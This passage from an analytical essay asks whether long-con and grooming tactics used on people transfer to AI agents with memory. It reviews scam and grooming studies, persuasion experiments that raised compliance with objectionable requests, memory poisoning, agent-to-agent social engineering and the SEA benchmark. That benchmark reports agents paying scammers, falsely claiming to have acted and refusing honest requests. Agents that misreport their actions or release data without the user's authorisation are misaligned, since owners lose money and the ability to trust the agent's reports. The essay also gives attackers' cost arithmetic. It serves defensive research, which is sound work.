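The researchers then ran CHATTERBOX for seven weeks in the summer of 2025, and its decoys talked to 568 scammer accounts. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest had 487 messages over 46 days. Scammers often asked to change platforms early on, though the paper gives conflicting figures: either 63.4% or about a third of conversations, after a median of either 11 or 24 messages.

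Cryptocurrency addresses appeared in only 2.9% of conversations, typically after about 74 messages. About half the conversations had ended by the 26th message. The transcripts therefore contain much more evidence about how scammers make friends than about how they take the money. Spokoyny and colleagues knew of no other collection of scam transcripts, public or private, that could fill this gap.

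The scammers applied little pressure during the friendly part of the scam. An AI classifier detected attempts to be likeable in 95.7% of conversations, but appeals to urgency or scarcity in only 6.7%. Some scammers even warned the decoys about other scammers, which made them seem honest and concerned.

### Victims' reports and missing failures

*An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (Acharya and Holz, 2024) covers many more cases in less detail. It draws on 2,570 victim accounts from 1,478 reports to Chainabuse, a database of cryptocurrency abuse, and to California's state scam tracker. Of the 1,593 accounts that named a place of first contact, 508 named WhatsApp, the most common, and 95 named Tinder. Of the 1,427 accounts that explained how the relationship developed, 291 described a friendship and 278 described trust that grew through personal stories and regular contact. A scammer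 can therefore build trust without romance, as Holm does.

Another 1,280 accounts described emotional manipulation. The most common tactic was overwhelming declarations of love (340), followed by guilt about not trusting the scammer (290), urgency (260), pressure to keep the relationship secret (210) and promises about the future (180). These counts add up to 1,280, so each account seems to have been given only one label, even though a scammer can use several tactics. A language model categorized many of the accounts, and the researchers checked 30% to 50% by hand.

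Urgency accounts for about 20% of these reports but appeared in fewer than 7% of the CHATTERBOX conversations. The researchers counted urgency differently in each study, but timing could also explain much of the gap. Victims report a scam after they have been through all of it and lost money, while most of the decoys' conversations ended before the scammer asked for any. If so, scammers mostly apply pressure late, after they have built trust.

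These scams also end with rising fees, as in advance-fee fraud. In 275 accounts, victims said they had to pay a fee or tax to withdraw their investment, and then faced further fees. By then, the victim has seen what looks like their own money on a screen, which probably makes each fee easier to justify than a fee for an unexpected lottery prize.

These reports can't show how common grooming is, because Acharya and Holz chose some of them for describing a long period of it. They also surveyed 584 people in the United States, 20 of whom said they had been victims of this kind of scam. Of the 19 who said how long the scammer had spent building trust, 12 said four weeks or less and five said more than three months. Holm's six weeks was longer than most of the periods in this small group. Everyone in the survey was under 45, whereas Whitty's participants were between 38 and 71, so older victims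 might give different answers.

Almost nobody in these studies ignored the scammer. Someone who deletes a wrong-number text has no reason to report it to a fraud database, and even the four people in Whitty's study who lost no money felt that a scammer had deceived them. A hundred victims who describe months of patient attention could come from 200 attempts or from 20,000. The studies therefore don't show whether patience wins over enough extra people to justify the time it takes, a question that Herley's model also left open.

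### An AI in the scammer's place

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment that did count refusals. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o summarizing earlier days so that the agent could remember them. Both partners followed plans based on scammers' methods but kept the conversations platonic. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was an AI.

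On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, ten (46%) complied with the AI's request and four (18%) with the human's. The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy overall and sent it about 70% to 80% of their messages. When the AI forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, a simple apology restored their confidence.

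The difference in trust was statistically significant ($p = 0.007$), meaning that a gap this large would rarely appear by chance if people trusted both partners equally. The result for the apps is less certain. Ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's, but an exact test for paired answers uses only the people who installed one app and not the other. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

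The gap may have other explanations. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners had only six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice. The volunteers had to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment can't show whether the AI could have kept their attention without that rule. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, although the researchers say the reasons were unrelated to the study.

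A more basic problem is that the researchers, unlike Freedman and Fraser, had no control group that received only the final request, so the experiment can't show how much the week of trust-building increased compliance. Some volunteers might have installed the app if asked on the first day, especially since they knew they were in a research study. Installing a free app is also much less risky than sending someone your savings. Because the AI did the persuading, the result doesn't show how easily a person could win an AI's trust.

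Scam companies already use AI for some of this work. Thirty-four of the insiders gave interviews in late 2024 or 2025, and all 34 reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers use it mainly to translate messages, improve the writing and draft replies. None of the insiders described a company that had automated the whole trust-building stage, and they said trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

CHATTERBOX suggests that the cost of the AI may no longer be much of an obstacle. Its language model cost about $2 a day at its busiest. Even at that rate for all seven weeks, the cost would be about 17 cents for each of the 568 scammers it talked to, close to the 20 cents per conversation in the earlier example based on Herley's model. The comparison isn't exact, because CHATTERBOX used the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and insiders said their companies ban Chinese models for fear of government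 surveillance. The 17 cents also excludes the phones, accounts and people who supervised the conversations.

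## Do the stages of grooming come in a fixed order?

Whitty divided the romance scam into seven stages, while scam-company insiders and training manuals describe three. If the stages always came in the same order, a monitor could follow a relationship through them and raise an alarm before the last one. It might check for friendly conversation, then questions about the target's circumstances, then a request for money or access. If the order varies, it would miss a fraudster who made the request early or went back to small talk after a refusal.

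The scam studies didn't test the order. Researchers who study how adults groom children for sexual abuse have tested it, because they can use a public archive of online conversations with men who were later convicted.

### Where the stage models come from

Rachel O'Connell's 2003 model of online grooming is the best known. Black, Wollis and colleagues (2015) describe its five stages in *A linguistic analysis of grooming strategies of online child sex offenders*. In the friendship-forming stage, the offender gets to know the child. In the relationship-forming stage, he talks about the child's home and school life and listens sympathetically. In the risk-assessment stage, he assesses the risk of getting caught. In the exclusivity stage, he presents the relationship as a special bond that the child should keep secret, and in the sexual stage he makes his intentions plain. Some versions add a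 conclusion stage, in which he tries to arrange a meeting.

O'Connell used qualitative methods, and Black and colleagues knew of no earlier test of her model against data. She may not have claimed that the stages come in a strict order. According to *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka, 2012), she said the order and length of the stages could vary between conversations.

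*Entrapping the Innocent* (Olson, Daggs and colleagues, 2007) proposed luring communication theory, in which the offender gains access to a child, builds trust deceptively, isolates the child and then makes an approach. Isolation makes the child more dependent on the offender, according to Medical Xpress's account of the theory (2008). Olson and her colleagues built the theory by sorting material from existing publications into categories, a method called grounded theory.

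The Sexual Grooming Model, which Winters and Jeglic developed for in-person abuse, also has five stages. The offender chooses a victim, gains access to the child and isolates them, develops trust, accustoms the child to sexual topics and contact, and tries to keep the child silent after the abuse. Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020) checked the model in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*. They collected 77 behaviours from 51 articles and books, asked 18 experts to rate them, and kept the 42 that at least 14 experts considered relevant.

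The experts came from a list of people who had written those articles and books, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, although they rejected 35 of the behaviours. They also judged only whether each stage belonged to grooming, not when it happened. Winters and colleagues say they don't know whether offenders move through the stages in order. They suggest that an offender may skip a stage (a parent, for example, already has access to the child), return to an earlier one or combine two.

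Elliott's *A self-regulation model of sexual grooming* (2017) fits Holm best and has only two phases. The offender first builds rapport, offers incentives, lowers the target's inhibitions and protects himself from discovery. He then gradually reveals what he wants. Elliott doesn't require a sexual motive, so that the model can apply to other crimes. Holm's correction of the invoice would belong to the first phase and his request for the payment schedule to the second. However, Elliott assembled the model from earlier theories, so it isn't independent evidence that the phases come in this order.

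### What the transcripts show

Black and colleagues tested O'Connell's sequence on 44 transcripts from Perverted Justice, an American organisation whose adult volunteers posed as children online. On average, contact lasted nearly nine days and included about five separate conversations. The researchers divided each offender's messages into five parts with equal numbers of words and checked whether each stage's vocabulary was most common in the matching part.

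The word patterns mostly didn't fit the model. Words associated with friendship and relationships were about equally common throughout. Risk-assessment words should have peaked in the third fifth, but they were least common there and most common in the first two. Sexual words didn't peak in the last fifth. Only the exclusivity words roughly fitted the model, since they were more common in the third and fourth fifths than in the first.

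The frequency of friendship words stayed level partly because each new conversation began with talk about the day. An agent's sessions with a regular correspondent may well begin the same way. If so, a friendly opening would be little evidence of how far the relationship had progressed.

Word counts are a crude measure, though. The exclusivity category included "but", "without" and "would", and its score rose only from 17.9 to 20.3 per hundred words. So the researchers also read the transcripts and recorded where each offender first used certain tactics. Each percentage below covers only the offenders who used that tactic.

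| Part of the transcript | Flattery (39 offenders) | Parents' schedule (37) | Location or travel (44) | Love or trust (13) | Topic with an even chance in each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 82% | 41% | 52% | 15% | 52% |
| Second fifth | 8% | 27% | 30% | 31% | 26% |
| Third fifth | 5% | 16% | 14% | 15% | 13% |
| Fourth fifth | 3% | 16% | 5% | 31% | 6% |
| Last fifth | 3% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 3% |

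Black and colleagues conclude that online offenders assess risk and opportunity much earlier than the model predicts. They suggest that an offender who can contact many strangers wants to know quickly which of them are worth his time. The scam companies screen their targets early for the same reason.

The table may exaggerate how early these questions come. The last column shows when a topic would first appear if an offender had a 50% chance of raising it in each fifth, regardless of what he had said before. That would usually be near the beginning, because later mentions don't count. The real figures for location and travel nearly match this column, which suggests that offenders raise these topics at any time rather than at an early stage. Flattery is the only tactic in the table that clearly belongs at the start.

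Dividing the transcripts into equal parts also assumes that the stages are equally long, and Gupta and colleagues found that they aren't. A psychologist on their team labelled 75 Perverted Justice conversations (47,416 lines) using the six-stage version of O'Connell's model. Relationship-forming took up about 40% of the lines, the sexual stage 24% and the conclusion stage 17%. Friendship-forming, risk assessment and exclusivity each took up less than 8%.

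Even allowing for these uneven lengths, the stages don't follow a strict sequence. If they did, risk assessment would begin only after relationship-forming had ended, at least 40% of the way through. Yet 41% of the offenders who asked about the parents' schedule did so in the first fifth.

Gupta and colleagues also counted how often a conversation moved from one stage to another. A conversation that went through six stages in order would change stage five times. Their figures imply about 2,020 changes, or an average of 27 per conversation. In 404 of these, or about five per conversation on average, the conversation moved from arranging a meeting back to another stage. These offenders didn't wait until the end to ask for a meeting, which is the closest equivalent to Holm's exploitation request.

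Conversation lengths varied widely, so a few very long conversations may account for many of the changes between stages. The labelling rules also fixed part of the order in advance, because exchanging contact details counted as friendship-forming early in a conversation and as relationship-forming later. This makes the finding that nearly every conversation began with friendship-forming less informative than it seems. But the rule would make the stages look more orderly than they were, so it can't explain why the conversations kept moving between them.

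Larger studies haven't settled the question. *Linguistic analysis of chat transcripts from child predator undercover sex stings* (2017) covers 590 stings across the United States, but it measures word use, not the order of stages. Chiang and Grant, in *Online grooming*, looked much more closely at the structure of the conversations and identified 14 "moves", but they had only seven transcripts.

Studies of conversations with real children are smaller still. Kloess, Hamilton-Giachritsis and Beech (2019), in *Offense Processes of Online Sexual Grooming and Abuse of Children*, examined five offenders and found that only two used any grooming. Most interactions by the other three were direct. Five offenders are too few to show how common the direct approach is, but a monitor that waited for a friendship to form would have missed most of what these three did.

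### The problem with decoys

The adults who posed as children may have changed the order of the stages. According to Black and colleagues, Perverted Justice volunteers waited for the offender to start the conversation. If it turned sexual, they played along and agreed to meet, often inviting him to a house where the police would arrest him. A real child might have refused, changed the subject or stopped replying. An offender who met no resistance had less reason to spend time building trust, so the early requests in these transcripts may partly reflect how willing the volunteers seemed.

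The archive also leaves out many offenders, because it contains only men who kept talking until the police could arrest them and a court convicted them. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (Lykousas and Patsakis, 2020) points out that the volunteers couldn't send pictures or appear on camera. Offenders who wanted these things quickly would probably have moved on to someone else. Their absence would make grooming look slower than it is, while the volunteers' cooperation would make it look faster. Nobody has measured either effect, so the timings in these studies are poor estimates of how long real grooming takes.

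The volunteers probably had less influence on the finding that offenders move back and forth between stages. Their cooperation could have encouraged a man to suggest a meeting early, but it doesn't obviously explain why he would keep returning to the subject. They may still have caused some of the repetition, since they needed him to turn up.

### The same behaviour in honest relationships

Even a reliable order would be of little use for detecting grooming if honest relationships followed it too. Jeglic, Winters and Johnson (2023), in *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors*, surveyed 411 adults who had experienced abuse as children and 502 who hadn't. Those in the first group described their abuser, while those in the second each described a man they had spent a lot of time with as a child, such as a relative, family friend or teacher.

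Some forms of trust-building barely distinguished the two groups. Among those who had experienced abuse, 72% described the man as charming or likeable, compared with 75% of the others. Gifts and other rewards were about as common in both groups (24% and 19%), and a good reputation in the community was less common among abusers (21% and 30%). Attention to the child and favouritism were better signs, each about twice as common among abusers (58% and 30% for attention, 33% and 16% for favouritism). In relative terms, the groups differed much more on isolation and secrecy. In the abused group, 29% said the man had separated them from friends and family, compared with 2% of the others, and 32% said he had encouraged secrets, compared with 3%.

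Suppose that one in a hundred relationships between a man and a child is abusive. If the man is charming, the risk stays at about 1%, but if he separates the child from friends and family, it rises to about 12%. Isolation is therefore a much better warning sign, though most men who isolate a child would still be innocent. Secrecy may come too late to help as a warning sign, because in the Sexual Grooming Model it comes after the abuse has begun.

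Lykousas and Patsakis report that early attempts to detect offenders automatically produced many false positives, because flirting between consenting adults resembles parts of grooming.

### Grooming is easier to recognise afterwards

The people in the survey by Jeglic and colleagues already knew whether the man had abused them, which may have affected what they remembered and how they interpreted it. Winters and Jeglic (2016), in *I Knew It All Along*, measured this kind of hindsight in an experiment with 526 students. Each student read a story about a baseball coach and a boy on his team, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the coach was to be an abuser.

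Students who read a story containing common grooming behaviours gave an average rating of 31. A second group read the same story with an extra paragraph about the coach's conviction. The researchers told this group to estimate what they would have thought without knowing about the conviction, and their average was 61. A third group, whose story contained no grooming behaviours, gave an average of 17.

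So the students noticed something, since 31 is well above 17, but few would have been confident enough to act on it. Knowing about the conviction also made students more likely to object to the coach's behaviour. Of those who knew, 75% said that some of it was inappropriate, compared with 52% of those who didn't. Students most often objected to physical contact and to time alone with children, and seldom to his kindness or his choice of a vulnerable child.

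Spenard and Cash's *Retrospective Perceptions of Grooming in Same-Sex versus Opposite-Sex Child Sexual Abuse* (2022) replicated the hindsight effect. Students' ability to recognise grooming in advance is less certain. In another experiment, described in Winters and Jeglic's *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (2016), students gave about the same ratings to stories illustrating different stages of grooming and to a story with no grooming.

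Hindsight could also have made the stage models look tidier. Much of the evidence for them comes from offenders and victims whose cases had already been discovered. Someone who knows that a relationship ended in abuse can interpret an earlier gift as preparation for it, even if it looked like an ordinary gift at the time. Similarly, if Holm's request led to a theft, an investigator would probably find his earlier emails suspicious, although the clerk who read them had good reason not to.

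### Modelling stages as recurring activities

For someone modelling a slow attack, the transcripts support treating stages as activities that can happen at any time. Instead of putting Holm in a single stage, the model would estimate how he divides each session among activities such as being helpful, finding out about the company and asking for things. If $p_t(a)$ is the share of session $t$ that he spends on activity $a$, then

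$$\sum_a p_t(a)=1.$$

In this model, several activities can occur in the same session, and any of them can return later. A strict sequence would instead give one activity a share of 1 in each session and the rest a share of 0. The model should also allow an exploitation request in any session, including the first.

There is fairly strong evidence that the activities recur, but much weaker evidence that their mix changes steadily. Flattery comes early, and exclusivity words become somewhat more common later, but most other differences between the fifths were small or inconsistent. A monitor therefore shouldn't rely on a gradual shift in the tone of Holm's emails to reveal what he is doing. Gupta and colleagues labelled no ordinary conversations for comparison, so their figures can't be used to tell whether honest people move between these activities just as often.

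## Which parts of the human pattern carry over to an agent with memory?

Some parts of a long con depend on feelings that an agent gives no sign of having. The victims Whitty studied reread their supposed partners' messages between conversations, but an agent does nothing between sessions, so it can't look forward to an email from Holm. Loneliness therefore has no obvious counterpart in an agent. But the agent's memory can store a record of Holm's good conduct and retrieve it whenever Holm writes, so that part of the con does carry over.

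It is less clear whether money already spent influences an agent as it does a person. Victims of advance-fee fraud often pay again because they have paid before, and an agent's memory could also contain a record of earlier payments. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran a classic experiment on this tendency with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a financial executive who had put $10 million into one of two divisions and now had another $20 million to divide between them. When the first choice had turned out badly, the model gave that division $4.65 million on average, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when a predecessor had made the choice. People in the original experiment were most likely to keep investing when the bad choice had been their own.

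The result changed with the setting. When two copies of the model decided together as equals, they kept backing the failing division in 99.2% of trials. In another scenario, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for twenty years and whose own finances depended on it. It gave that division about 69% of the money, but the scenario combined too many pressures to tell which one mattered. *CogBias* (2026) also cites Malberg and colleagues' finding that language models recommend continuing with failing projects when someone mentions the sunk costs. A fee ladder might therefore work on some agents, but an earlier payment alone doesn't seem to be enough to keep an agent paying.

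### Small agreements

There is better evidence that the human pattern carries over for test requests. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tried seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning enabled. They asked the models how to make six regulated substances, chosen because the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a similar control prompt that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. Another AI model graded the answers, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

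| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Compliance in control | Compliance with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model had already answered | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A claimed family tie | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A remark that other people do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A short deadline | 54% | 63% |
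| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | More effort behind a favour | 24% | 31% |

Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. It increased compliance for every model and every principle, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The percentages would differ for other requests, since the researchers chose borderline ones.

Commitment, the principle behind foot-in-the-door, had the largest effect, but the seven comparisons weren't equally strict tests. In the published example for commitment, the control had no earlier exchange, so the increase could come from something like consistency or from the model having a full answer to a similar question in its context. In the example for reciprocity, both versions included a favour, and only the effort behind it differed. The seven-point rise therefore doesn't measure the effect of a favour like Holm's correction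 of the invoice compared with no favour.

For unity, a few words claiming a family tie almost doubled compliance, whereas a romance scammer may spend months making someone feel like family. This suggests that an attacker may be able to claim a relationship with an agent without building one.

The same group's earlier experiment, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), used 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini and found a much larger overall increase in compliance, from 33.3% to 72.0%. For requests to insult the researcher, asking for a milder insult first raised compliance from 19% to 100%. The researchers attribute the smaller effect in 2026 partly to the newer models' reasoning and partly to a harder request, so the difference between the two results doesn't reflect progress alone.

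All three models in the 2026 experiment were smaller versions, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication with agents, but it used an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Boots had an agent running on this model agree to help prepare a briefing. A second agent then asked it to release the briefing, although its user hadn't authorised the release. The first agent tried to release it in 26 of 60 cases (43%) when the request didn't mention the agreement, and in 58 of 60 (97%) when the request cited the agreement as a reason. The facts in the briefing were correct in both conditions, so the agent's only error was trying to release it without permission.

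Boots also found that agents that had made no earlier agreement tried to release the briefing in all 60 cases. The agreement alone therefore didn't produce the increase in compliance that foot-in-the-door predicts in people. If anything, it made the agent more careful, perhaps because it included a promise to mark claims as verified only when records supported them. The attacker benefited from *citing* the agreement. Boots treats this control as secondary because the earlier conversation differed in other ways too.

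Neither experiment put a delay between the two requests. In the human studies, a delay did not change the foot-in-the-door effect. A delay could matter a great deal for Holm, because by the sixth week the agent has at most a note in its memory about the payment schedule it sent in the fourth week. A one-line note may have much less effect than a full exchange a moment earlier.

### Comparing the elements

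Routine may carry over through stored procedures. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that plants false records of past successes, and assumes that agents imitate what they remember as successful without checking whether it was correct. A true record could have the same effect. If the agent has sent Holm documents five times without trouble, its stored procedure may be to send whatever he asks for. The agent's owner can delete that procedure, whereas a person who breaks off a daily correspondence has to live with the gap it leaves.

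Scammers isolate victims from friends who might object, but an attacker would isolate an agent from anything that could contradict him. In the harder tasks of SEA, the social engineering benchmark, He and colleagues made the agent's means of verification unavailable. In the hardest tasks, the attacker's accomplices controlled those means and confirmed his story, much as the invented diplomats did in the scams described in Whitty's interviews.

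| Element of the long con | Possible counterpart in an agent | Evidence for the match | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Harmless messages that reveal which agents reply and what they can do | Indirect: scam companies screen people this way | Many agents use the same few models, so an attacker can practise on his own copy |
| Rapport | Friendly messages and praise | Weak: praise raised compliance by seven points in the tests by Meincke and colleagues | Nothing suggests that affection grows over months |
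| Routine | Stored procedures from earlier requests that went well | Plausible: *MemoryGraft* relies on agents copying remembered successes | The owner can delete the procedure |
| Isolation | Means of verification that the attacker blocks or controls | Moderate: He and colleagues simulate both | The agent has no embarrassment to hide, and the owner can read its messages |
| Test request | A small request that the agent grants | Fairly strong within one conversation, weaker across sessions | In the tests by Boots, agents with no earlier agreement complied at least as often |
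| Crisis | An urgent deadline | Weak: a deadline raised compliance by nine points | The agent can often check a claim in seconds, so urgency is a poor reason to skip the check |
| Repeat exploitation | A false memory or changed setting that affects later sessions | Strong for memory poisoning | Correcting the entry can stop it at once, whereas some of Whitty's victims believed the same scammer again |
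| Money already spent | A record of earlier payments | Mixed: Barkett and colleagues found little effect on a model deciding alone | The money belongs to the owner, not the agent |
| A good reputation | Notes that describe someone as reliable | Indirect: Kwon's models acted on false job titles in memory | Kwon didn't test true records of good conduct |

Isolation and repeat exploitation carry over mainly because of how the agent's software works, and neither requires the agent to respond socially. Rapport and crisis depend more on social pressure, and the evidence that they carry over is weaker.

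### How much a good record is worth

A good reputation helps Holm only if the agent does more for people who have one. Jøsang and Ismail's *The Beta Reputation System* (2002) offers a simple rule for turning past conduct into an estimate of reliability. The agent starts by treating every level of reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ good dealings and no bad ones, the estimated chance that the next will be good is

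$$r_n=\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

A stranger scores 0.5, someone with three good dealings scores 0.8, and someone with 18 scores 19/20, or 0.95. If the agent accepts new bank details only from people who score at least 0.95, Holm has to behave well 18 times. If each good dealing costs him $c$ and the fraud brings in $G$, the plan is profitable once

$$G>18c.$$

At $20 per conversation, as in the earlier example based on Herley's model, the fraud has to bring in more than $360, compared with more than $3.60 at 20 cents per conversation.

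The agent might instead raise its limit gradually. Suppose an honest dealing is worth $b$ to the owner and a dishonest one costs $L$. An agent that relies on its estimate would accept the risk if

$$r_n b>(1-r_n)L,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad L<(n+1)b.$$

The amount it will risk therefore grows by $b$ with every good dealing. If $b$ is $100, the agent will risk up to $100 on a stranger and up to $1,900 on Holm after 18 dealings. If Holm then takes as much as he can, his profit is about

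$$(n+1)b-nc=b+n(b-c).$$

When each dealing costs him $20, every extra one adds $80 to his profit, so he should keep waiting if there is no risk of discovery. If each extra dealing has a 5% chance of exposing him before he can take anything, he should stop waiting after about 14, and he will get that far only about half the time.

Now suppose that the agent's permissions don't rise with familiarity, so Holm can never take more than a fixed amount $M$. His profit after $n$ good dealings is then

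$$M-nc,$$

which is highest when $n=0$. Patience gains him nothing and costs him $c$ each time. This works only if something other than the agent's opinion of Holm enforces the limit. An agent that refused strangers but accepted friends, even with the same maximum payment, would still reward his patience. In Boots's tests of defences, a separate gateway enforced the user's actual permissions regardless of what the agent tried to do.

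The economist Joel Sobel analyzed the attacker's side of this problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, someone repeatedly receives advice without knowing whether the adviser is a friend, who shares their interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. After each decision, they learn whether the advice was true. An enemy may tell the truth for a while to build credibility, then lie when enough is at stake, which destroys that credibility.

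Sobel's receiver knows that an enemy might behave this way and allows for it when deciding how much to trust the sender. The beta rule makes no such allowance, so it counts a correct delivery date as evidence about a change of bank details, even though Holm had nothing to gain by lying about the date. A flawless record could even be slightly suspicious. If honest suppliers make a mistake in one dealing out of 20, only about 40% of them will complete 18 dealings without one. If impostors never make mistakes, a perfect record makes the odds that Holm is an impostor about 2.5 times higher. That would raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 400, so nearly everyone with a perfect record would still be honest.

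Holm may also do better than Sobel's enemy after his first lie, because the furniture maker won't learn that the payment went to the wrong account until the real supplier complains. The agent could make several more payments before then. These models show what a patient attacker would gain from an agent that followed the rule. Whether real agents extend trust this way depends on their design and has to be measured.

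### Two attacks with long preparation

The attack on XZ Utils shows that some attackers will spend years earning trust if it gives them enough access. XZ Utils is free compression software included in many versions of Linux. In 2021, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how a contributor called "Jia Tan" sent a harmless first patch in October 2021. In 2022, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. The same attackers may have run those accounts, but nobody has proved it.

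By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the software directly and was soon publishing new releases. That year, Jia Tan also became the contact for bug reports from an automated testing service, and got the service to change a setting to one that would help hide the later attack. In February 2024, a release included a backdoor that could have let the attackers run commands on affected computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it about a month later after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. The backdoor hadn't yet reached most stable versions of Linux.

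The preparation took about 28 months and fits the reputation model well. The useful patches were the good dealings, and Jia Tan gained more permissions as they accumulated. No AI system was involved, however. The attackers gained the trust of a person, who gave them access to the software.

The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved an AI system. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the campaign began in June, when an engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malware instead. Binance detected the malware and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team that developed its cryptocurrency wallets.

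The hackers used a sham job to reach another engineer. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, describes how a supposed project director approached him on a genuine job site, and how a fake HR representative and a fake chief executive then interviewed him. The hackers earned his trust partly by sharing a social media account with personal photos and videos, then gave him a work assignment that contained malicious code. All this happened in September, so winning over the engineer took a month at most, although the whole campaign lasted about five months.

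Later in the attack, on 20 October, the hackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines, according to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). They started moving the money nine days later. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied involvement.

Binance calls its AI tooling "compromised", but none of these accounts describes the hackers building a relationship with it. The hackers won over the engineer, then misused the tool from inside the company. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues that the only new part of the attack was the use of the victim's own AI. He says of the other, familiar steps, "None of it required a model." The theft is therefore evidence that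 AI tools can give attackers valuable access, but not that anyone has slowly gained an agent's trust.

Segal also points out that victims of a fake job interview are less likely to report it, because doing so would reveal that they were looking for another job. He had no information that this happened at Binance. Victims of advance-fee fraud were often secretive too. An agent has one advantage over the engineer here, because it has no job search to conceal.

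### Why would an attacker wait?

The slow attack would be a minor threat if a single message usually worked, because nobody would spend six weeks on something they could do in a minute. There is good evidence that quick attacks often work. Within a single conversation, He and colleagues got past every unmodified model they tested. Dash and colleagues poisoned an agent's memory in about half their attempts, with no earlier relationship. In Boots's experiment, agents with no earlier agreement tried to release the briefing every time.

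A little arithmetic shows how much more effective patience would have to be. Let $p$ be the success rate of a one-message attack and $P$ the success rate of an attack that needs 18 good dealings before the final request. Suppose that every message costs the same, both attacks steal the same amount and the attacker has plenty of targets. The slow attack uses 19 times as many messages, so it produces more thefts for the same money only if

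$$P>19p.$$

If the quick attack works 10% of the time, the slow attack can't be the better choice. It would have to succeed more than 19 times as often, and even if it always worked, it would succeed only ten times as often. If better defences reduce the quick attack's success rate to 1%, the slow attack is the better choice if it works more than 19% of the time.

Slow attacks therefore become more worthwhile as one-message attacks get harder, and some of them are getting harder. Knowledge at Wharton reports that newer models seem more difficult to sway than those in the 2025 persuasion experiment. In one comparison by He and colleagues, adding safety instructions reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, though it was still 45% when the attacker also used prompt injection. But better defences could weaken slow attacks just as much. Commitment raised compliance by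 81 points in the insult test and by 36 points in the later experiment, so resistance to this kind of persuasion may be improving too.

The calculation is different when targets are scarce. There was only one XZ Utils, and no single message would have persuaded Collin to give a stranger control of it. A clumsy first attempt might also have put him on his guard. An attacker with one valuable target should compare the total profit from each method, and patience is then worthwhile if

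$$(P-p)G>18c.$$

If the payment is $8,000 and each message costs 20 cents, it would have to raise the chance of success by only about 0.05 percentage points to cover its cost. This estimate leaves out the weeks of waiting and the risk of discovery, but it suggests that attackers have much less reason to hurry when messages are cheap.

Attackers can also make many patient attempts. Suspected North Korean hackers targeting Binance needed to deceive only one engineer. Binance says it stopped 57 such attempts in 2026, several of which used fake job offers.

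## How often are today's agents taken in?

In the most direct test of AI agents so far, scammers got agents to pay money or reveal sensitive information in 17% to 94% of conversations, depending on the model and the language. An attacker who can make many attempts needs only a few to succeed, so even the lowest of these rates would be more than enough.

Each of those scams took place within a single conversation. Other experiments have tested longer attacks and planted memories, but each covers only part of what Holm does.

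### Scams within one conversation

The test was SEA, the social engineering benchmark. He and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios for it, half in Chinese and half in English, based on documented fraud cases and advice from anti-fraud specialists. In each one, GPT-5.4 plays a scammer who can reach the agent only by sending messages. The agent works for a fictional owner and can use the owner's simulated bank accounts, contacts and other apps.

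The scammer spends the first three rounds building trust, then makes increasingly large requests. In one scenario, the scammer poses as the owner's mother, says that his father is in hospital, and asks for $50 for parking and food. Later requests go up to $500. The scammer gives up after five refusals in a row.

| Model | Attack success rate, Chinese | Attack success rate, English | Claims the agent checked | False claims to have acted | Honest requests refused |
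|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | not tested | 13.8% | 54 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 9.5% | 64 | 45% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 195 | 37.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 50.0% | 14.2% | 212 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 11.5% | 287 | 5% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 39.4% | 15.1% | 216 | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% | 15.3% | 187 | 0% |
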